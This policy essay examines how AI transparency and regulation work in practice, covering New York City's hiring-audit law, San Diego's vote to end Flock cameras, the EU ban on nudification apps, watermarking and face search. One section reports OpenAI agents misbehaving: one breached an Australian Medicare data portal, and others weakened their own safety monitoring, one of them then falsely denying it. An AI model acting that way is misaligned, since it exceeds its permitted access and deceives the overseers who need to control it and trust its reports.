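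In August 2026, City & State (2026) reported on a follow-up review by the State Comptroller, which found that New York City's government still lacked a complete inventory of its AI tools and relied on agencies to report them. A city spokesman replied that the latest annual report had listed a record number of tools.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to diagnose these failures. It discusses rules that make developers disclose the data used to train AI models and describes three fallacies, each of which involves overlooking a gap.

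- The *specification gap* lies between the goal of a rule and the information it requires. California's AB 2013 makes developers publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contains personal information. A woman who wants to know if a developer used her posts on a medical forum will learn only that the data included some people's personal information. To find out about her own posts, she would need a way to check whether a particular text was in the data.
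- The *enforcement gap* lies between what companies must disclose and what anyone can verify. An official can't check a data summary simply by questioning the finished model, because a model may have memorised a text without ever repeating it. Nor do its answers reveal whether people consented to the use of their data.
- The *impact gap* lies between disclosure and a change in what developers do or what the public understands. A developer may publish an accurate and relevant summary that nobody acts on.

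The impact ratios published under New York City's Local Law 144 describe how whole groups fared, so an applicant can't use them to learn whether hiring software judged her fairly. The Comptroller documented poor enforcement. Researchers can't measure the law's effect on discrimination because they can't tell whether an employer that posted no audit broke the law or wasn't covered by it. More inspectors would improve enforcement, but the council would have to amend the law to make the information more useful or to require employers to act on it.

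Two of this critique's co-authors, Rishi Bommasani and Kevin Klyman, helped create the Foundation Model Transparency Index. They still support transparency, and the paper recommends technical research and policy changes that would make disclosure rules more effective.

### San Diego switches off its cameras

The best recent evidence for disclosure comes from San Diego. On 16 November 2026 its council voted 7–0, with two members absent, to stop the police using about 500 automatic licence-plate readers supplied by Flock. Officers lost access by noon the next day, except for two administrators closing the system down, according to PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off. San Diego has long battled surveillance* (2026), a newspaper article republished by a group that campaigned against the cameras. San Diego appears to be the largest American city to have shut off such a network.

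Under San Diego's surveillance oversight law, the Trust Ordinance, the city council reviews the police's surveillance tools every year and may withdraw its approval. The council voted to end the contract for Flock cameras as part of that review, according to NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026). This does not by itself show that the council ended the contract because of what the police had to report about the cameras.

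The order of events suggests a more complicated explanation. San Diego's council had reviewed the same licence plate cameras in 2025 and approved them. Opposition then grew, helped by a coalition of civil rights, immigrant and privacy groups and by fears that the data would serve the Trump administration's immigration crackdown. Stephen Whitburn, a councillor who had supported the cameras, changed his mind in October 2026. On 21 October a council committee voted to end their use, as Bowen (2026) reported in *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock ALPR*.

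On 12 November, news came out that police investigators had used the plate readers to follow one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim he was suspected of having a relationship with. McWhinney (2026), in *San Diego Police Used Flock to Surveil Officers, Domestic Violence Victim*, reported that some people considered this a clear violation of the city's policy on the cameras. The information came from a police internal affairs file, according to Letoi (2026), in *Renewed calls for city to remove license plate readers*, not from the annual surveillance report. Two more councillors who had voted for the cameras in 2025, Raul Campillo and Marni von Wilpert, then withdrew their support. Their votes gave opponents enough to override a mayoral veto, and the mayor announced that he wouldn't issue one.

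So the contents of the mandatory report probably didn't decide the vote, but the rules around it still mattered. Critics could accuse the police of breaking a specific written policy, though the police maintained that it allowed such investigations and said they had used the readers in six of them. The annual review also let the council act without a new law or a lawsuit. The council had planned to discuss the cameras in December, and its president brought the item forward after the news broke. In a city without such a review, the same scandal might have led only to a promise to investigate.

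The council also voted 5–2 to withdraw approval for the cameras on its "smart streetlights", but it renewed approval for dozens of other police surveillance tools. This is one indication of how often such a reviewer refuses approval. The two tools the council rejected had become a public controversy, and it may have kept the others because they were less harmful or because nobody had campaigned against them.

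San Diego had also switched off an earlier camera system, on 3,000 streetlights, in 2020. The city's sustainability department had promoted the cameras as a way to study traffic and parking. Police began using the footage to solve crimes in 2018, and residents protested when they found out. Some of the footage later helped to convict a sheriff's deputy who had shot a fleeing man, so turning cameras off can also remove evidence against the police.

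Other withdrawals followed a similar pattern. New Orleans police suspended their unreported face recognition alerts after a newspaper asked for records, and San Francisco's police cut off the regional fusion centre's access to licence-plate data after an audit. In each city, somebody who could stop a specific use learned about it. Job seekers in New York cannot stop an employer from using its software, and the city department that could fine employers rarely checked on them.

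### Incident reports from AI developers

AI developers have started to disclose much more about what goes wrong with their systems. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had misbehaved. Most dated from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Few companies in any industry volunteer so many accounts of their own failures, and other developers can learn from these accounts.

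The most serious known case for a government also shows the limits of disclosure. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't hear about it until September, as Information Age reports in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". For at least two months, the officials responsible for the portal could not respond to the breach.

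The consequences of publication in this case came from the government, which began planning tougher rules. A reporting deadline might have brought the news out sooner. SB 53 sets one, but only for reports to California's officials, and it isn't clear that the Medicare breach would have counted as a critical incident.

It is harder to tell whether disclosure has changed how OpenAI runs its agents. The number of published cases is a poor guide because it depends on how hard the company looks for them and which ones it decides to release. If the total rose next year, that could mean the agents had become more dangerous or that staff had become better at catching dangerous behaviour. To distinguish between these, outsiders would need to know how many tasks the agents performed and what share of them someone checked.

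Even an honest company can report only what it notices. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that on 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

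## Which rules survive when anyone can run the capability

Inspectors know where to find police forces, employers and AI companies, but a man can make a fake nude picture of a colleague at home within minutes, and nobody need know unless he shares it. The EU now applies both a ban and a disclosure rule to the software he would use, so these images are a good test of what each rule achieves when anyone can run the capability. The ban, which also covers systems that make child sexual abuse material, began to apply on 2 December 2026. The grace period for marking the output of older generators ended the same day (Faisal, 2026, *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*).

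### Why the original bans missed these systems

In its May 2026 review, the European Commission concluded that the existing prohibitions on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people did not cover such systems, because the systems do not manipulate children or other victims into harmful behaviour.

Both of those bans apply only if a system distorts somebody's behavior. The woman in the fake picture does nothing, and may not know that it exists. The man who ordered it got what he asked for, so nobody deceived him. The harm is serious, but it doesn't happen in the way the bans describe, so no strict reading of "significant harm" would have made them apply.

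The review didn't prompt the new ban. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) reports that after the chatbot Grok gained image-editing features in late December 2025, users of the social network X made and shared large numbers of fake sexual images of women and girls. By February 2026 governments were discussing a Spanish proposal for a prohibition. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) records that Belgium and Ireland supported the proposal. Slovenia also supported it but warned against duplicating existing law, and Finland opposed adding any new bans because they could delay the rest of the package.

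The EU adopted the law a little over six months after the scandal, with application starting about eleven months after it. That is fast for EU legislation, but the apps had been spreading for years before Grok, so the list of bans was out of date for much longer than that.

### Two tests for suppliers and one for users

Point (ba) of Article 5 covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. According to the preamble to the EU's amendment, content is realistic if the face, voice or body is credible, even if the setting is absurd. The ban does not cover cartoons, or edits that leave the degree of nudity unchanged, such as brightening an existing picture.

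The ban in point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic material that depicts no real child. It applies regardless of consent. National law may make exceptions for police work and for testing whether a system complies.

A new paragraph, (1a), then sets out who breaks these bans. In Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, a provider can do so in two ways:

- Making the forbidden material is the system's intended purpose. The Act works out the purpose from the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents.
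- The purpose is innocent, but the forbidden output is foreseeable and reproducible, users can get it without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

For deployers, only the purpose of the use counts. A shop does nothing wrong if it uses a badly protected generator for its shoe adverts, or if its generator produces a nude picture by accident.

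The safeguards test makes relabelling much less useful to providers. If a site changed its advertising from nude pictures to "outfit editing", it might avoid the first test, but the safeguards test would still apply because its software would produce the same pictures.

### A dedicated site, a chatbot and an altered model

Suppose the man uses a website that offers to undress people in photographs. The site's operator might argue that its purpose is lawful because its customers have consent. In *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, Mantzarlis (2026) found that the main safeguards on the most popular sites were checkboxes and pop-up warnings where users confirm that they have consent. But according to the amendment's preamble, systems intended for intimate images should have a reliable way to collect and prove the depicted person's consent, and a box ticked by the man doesn't prove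 his colleague's. Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear* quotes the researcher Silvia Semenzin, who wants the burden of proving consent to fall on whoever creates or shares an image, so that victims don't have to prove that they refused.

Mantzarlis also tested ten sites with a photorealistic picture of a person who doesn't exist. None rejected it because of its content, eight began work without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. Because the test involved no real person, the results alone do not prove a violation. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators need either a full view of how the sites process photographs or legal protection for tests with pictures that real people donated.

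Suppose the man asks a general-purpose chatbot instead. OpenAI and Google block such requests, but users can get round the blocks (Koever 2026, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*). Under the law's preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, and providers should correct reported failures. A chatbot that occasionally produces a forbidden picture may therefore be lawful, but one that produced them in large numbers for weeks, as Grok did, probably would not be.

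This is closer to a product-safety duty than to the flat prohibition the word "ban" suggests. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a campaign group that supported the ban, had asked for liability to cover only systems without adequate safeguards. The drawback is uncertainty about which safeguards are adequate. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, points out that the Commission's 2025 guidelines don't cover the new bans. A consultation on draft guidelines runs until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

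The ban is weakest if the man downloads an open-weight image model whose safeguards somebody else has removed. Each of the three people involved can argue that the Act doesn't apply to them.

The company that released the original model can say that it included safeguards and that only a significant technical modification defeated them. An open-source licence alone doesn't protect it, because the Act's exemption for free software doesn't cover Article 5. But Koever explains that anyone who deliberately removes the safeguards from an open model is responsible for the result as a new system. AlgorithmWatch had warned that making the original developers liable for every misuse would cripple open research and leave the market to a few large companies.

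The person who altered the model may be an anonymous hobbyist. The Act defines making a system available on the market as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. Someone who posts a model outside any commercial activity could therefore argue that he never made it available on the market.

A private user probably has no deployer duties. A regulator might try to treat someone who alters a model for personal use as its provider, since "putting into service" includes supply for one's own use. But to enforce this, it would have to find out what is on people's home computers.

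Criminal law covers part of this gap. Making or possessing child sexual abuse material is generally a crime in EU countries. A 2024 directive on violence against women requires member states to have laws by June 2027 that punish people who make sexual fakes of adults and then publish them. If the man keeps the picture to himself, the directive doesn't require his country to punish him.

How much these gaps matter depends on how many people run altered models at home instead of using a website, and nobody seems to have measured that. The websites are now so easy to use that most people have little reason to run a model themselves. If regulators closed the sites, some users would presumably switch to running models at home.

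### The first days of the ban

*EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that on the morning the ban took effect, Mantzarlis could still open nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites in Germany and Italy. The other site, which is governed by Estonian law, appeared to have gone offline. The ten sites received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October 2026 and more than 38 million worldwide.

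A count on the first day shows how site owners prepared, but it is too early to judge enforcement. The authorities didn't look ready either. National regulators have to apply the bans, with the Commission coordinating. Germany's regulator has more than 40 new posts for its AI duties, Koever reports. Ireland, where Google and Meta have their European headquarters, set up its AI office only five months earlier. Austria had not named an authority, according to a statement its Green party issued the same day (Grüne, 2026).

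Over the longer term, lawsuits, website seizures and the approaching ban did not reduce traffic to sites that generate nonconsensual nudes. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports that one of the best-known sites had 1.98 million visits in October 2025, more than twice its monthly average between December 2024 and May 2025. Ten leading sites together had over 10 million visits that month. A year later, the top ten had 38 million. The two lists may contain different sites, so the real rate of growth is uncertain.

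A removed site also has many possible replacements. *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by ISD, a research group that studies online harm, counted 181 nudify sites, of which 163 opened in the United Kingdom in April 2026. Only two of those 163 checked that users were adults. But one site had 9 million unique visitors a month, out of a little over 40 million for all 181, so removing the largest few would inconvenience many people, at least until they found another.

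The EU accounts for about a sixth of visits to the top ten sites. If regulators only block the sites inside the EU, the businesses can survive on customers elsewhere, who can still upload photographs of Europeans. Requiring the owners to close the sites would cut off customers everywhere.

### What a mark on the picture can do

Article 50(2), the disclosure rule, requires providers to mark synthetic content using methods that are effective, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Tools that only help with standard editing are exempt. The maximum fine for ignoring the duty is less than half the maximum for breaking a ban. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes that the Commission has published draft guidelines on this article too.

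Even a perfect mark would do little for the man's colleague, because the picture humiliates her whether or not everyone at her office knows that software made it. Marks are more useful when the harm depends on deception, as with a forged video of a politician or a cloned voice asking for money. They could help her indirectly if social networks used them to detect and block fake nude pictures before anyone saw them.

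Labeling AI-made media works only if the mark lasts and the social network checks for it. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video, with its origin recorded in attached data, to eight social platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any indication that it was artificial. Marks embedded in the image itself last better than attached data. But Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* that, under assumptions they consider natural, a determined attacker can erase any such mark without badly damaging the picture, though most people who share pictures won't try.

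People who want to cause harm are the least likely to keep the marks that identify AI output, and anyone who runs an open-weight model at home can choose not to run the marking software. Marks can therefore label most output from honest users while missing the most harmful output. People who get used to seeing labels may also trust an unlabelled fake more.

The ban and the marking duty both apply to providers, so both become hard to enforce when anyone can run the capability and the provider may be a hobbyist whom nobody can identify. The ban has one advantage, which is that regulators can use it against a business that profits from the pictures. A site that marked every picture correctly would have fully complied with the disclosure rule.

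### Companies the sites depend on

Few of these sites could operate without ordinary companies. Mantzarlis found that they rely on firms such as Cloudflare and Google, and that the platform behind one of them was advertising on Meta's networks. These firms are much easier to regulate than the sites because they have staff, offices and reputations in Europe. According to NewsIreland.EU, the Commission has already asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent the tools from spreading.

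Pressure on app stores can work, but people can still reach the services through websites. The Dutch organisation Offlimits (2025) found no dedicated apps of this kind in Apple's or Google's store and concluded that the companies had apparently banned them successfully. But a Google search immediately brought up pages that reviewed and promoted the websites.

Advertising has been harder to control. Meta blocks searches for words like "nudify" and is suing one provider that advertised on its platforms, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X*. Yet Graphika's *Don't Look at This Photograph* identified four networks of Facebook pages that advertised nudify services between August 2025 and March 2026.

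According to ISD, search brought in 25% of traffic to the ten largest sites, social media 3.6% and display advertising 2.7%. If Google and the social networks removed every link and advertisement for these sites, they would cut off at most 31% of visits at first. More than half of visitors (52.4%) went straight to the site. Many of them must have first found it through a search or an advertisement, so the effect would probably grow, but slowly.

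Payment firms and hosting companies could do more, because a site needs payment services to earn money and hosting to stay online, however its visitors arrive. The companies the Austrian Greens hold responsible include Visa, Mastercard and Google. There seem to be no published figures on what happens to a site's traffic after card companies cut it off. Some sites would switch to other payment methods, and a site that offers free samples could keep causing harm for a while without any payments.

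In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) want the EU to impose duties of care on app stores, payment providers, hosts and domain name registrars. They also want search engines to drop every result from a site that authorities have seized. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found that 26 members still had search results associated with removed sites.

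Rules can also target companies that host models. At least two of the sites that Mantzarlis examined sent photographs to what they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, but a website that distributes altered versions can delete them. Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, forbids non-consensual sexual imagery, but an audit by the research group AI Forensics, described in The Next Web, found that only 3% of the small hosted applications it examined moderated their own output.

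The Next Web is only partly right to argue that bans like the EU's miss these applications because they are aimed at apps with a name and a download page. The EU's safeguards test doesn't depend on how anyone advertises a system, so it could cover an application whose maker never mentioned nudity. But the test is again hard to apply because the maker may be anonymous and unpaid, and Hugging Face may not count as the provider of other people's work.

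### Face search for the public

The same problem now affects the marchers whom police bans are supposed to protect. PimEyes is a search engine that lets anyone upload a photograph of a face to find other pictures of that face on the web. In 2022 Kashmir Hill of The New York Times tested it on a dozen colleagues, with their permission, for *A Face Search Engine Anyone Can Use Is Alarmingly Accurate*. PimEyes found pictures of all of them, including some they had never seen. It doesn't provide names, but the web pages it finds often include them.

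Clearview AI offers a service similar to PimEyes but sells it mainly to the police, because a 2022 settlement with the ACLU bars the company from giving most private businesses and individuals in the United States access to its database. In San Francisco, an officer at work may not use either service to identify someone in a photograph of a march. The marcher's employer can't use Clearview but can pay for PimEyes.

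The police ban is still justified, because the police have powers, such as arrest, that employers lack. But it doesn't protect someone who stays away from a march for fear of losing her job. PimEyes says people should search only for themselves or for those who have agreed, but like the nude-image sites, it relies largely on the user's word.

Anyone who has an image model's file needs nothing else to generate images. Face-matching software is also freely available, but it identifies strangers only if it has an enormous collection of photographs to search, and keeping that collection up to date takes servers, staff and income. Regulators can therefore still enforce rules on the data against a business long after the software has become free. The AI Act's ban on building face databases by untargeted scraping is a rule of this kind.

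European regulators may be unable to enforce their rules against the business, though. In September 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview €30.5 million for building its database illegally. Clearview replied that it had no place of business in the EU and that the fine was unenforceable. Regulators could still penalise its European customers, but this would deter a police force or a bank more than an individual subscriber with a grudge.

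### When a supplier sets its own limits

A company that runs its model on its own computers can also forbid certain uses. It can check what customers do and close their accounts, which no city or regulator can do as directly. These limits don't require legislation, and the company can extend them as soon as it sees a new abuse.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested whether a limit of this kind holds against a powerful customer. The company sought assurances that the military wouldn't use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's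 designation 2–1. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. That reasoning is a problem for all supplier limits, because a limit on use has little effect unless the supplier can influence the model. A customer that wants no limits can buy from a less demanding company or run an open-weight model. The open-weight model's licence may forbid surveillance, but its maker can't switch the model off.

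Anthropic's refusal made the question of military surveillance public and denied the Pentagon one of the strongest models on the terms it wanted. However, a private company chose which uses to forbid, and it could have chosen differently or given in. A surveillance ban passed by Congress would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it used.

### Whether resilience matters more

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) put their main hopes in institutional reform and in societal resilience, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI's risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will arrive at the pace that people and organisations change.

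Resilience to fake nude pictures would mean that schools and employers know how to respond, networks remove the pictures quickly, and victims get legal help. None of this depends on finding out who made a picture or which model they used, so it would work equally well whether the picture came from a website or from an altered model on a home computer. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* argued similarly in 2024 that society has to learn to avoid harmful uses, defend against them and repair the damage.

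The findings of Shultz and colleagues suggest a reply, although they weren't answering Kapoor and his co-authors. Shultz and colleagues object that current EU rules act only after the harm is done and leave victims to find and report the images. They linked 50 members of the European Parliament, including about one in six of the women, to such material. That count is broad, as it includes eight members, all women, who appeared in manipulated pictures that were still online, and 22 who had pages that put their portrait or biography next to a link to a nude-image tool. Quick removal would help these women, but somebody may already have copied the picture. AlgorithmWatch adds that the threat of such images has a "silencing effect" on women in public life, which removing them afterwards can't undo.

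The argument about slow organisational change also applies to some uses better than others. A hospital needs years to reorganise its work around AI, which gives regulators time to prepare. They don't get that time when a man can make a fake nude image of a colleague with just a phone and a photograph. Apps for making these images spread through schools before most teachers had heard of them.

Resilience measures also depend on some of the rules they are supposed to replace. Shultz and colleagues report that the United States and the United Kingdom now require platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours, while the EU sets no fixed deadline. A platform can meet such a deadline only if the law defines which images are forbidden, and a bank can more easily justify closing a site's account if the site's business is illegal. The EU's ban provides that definition even when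 it can't be enforced against the person who made the image.
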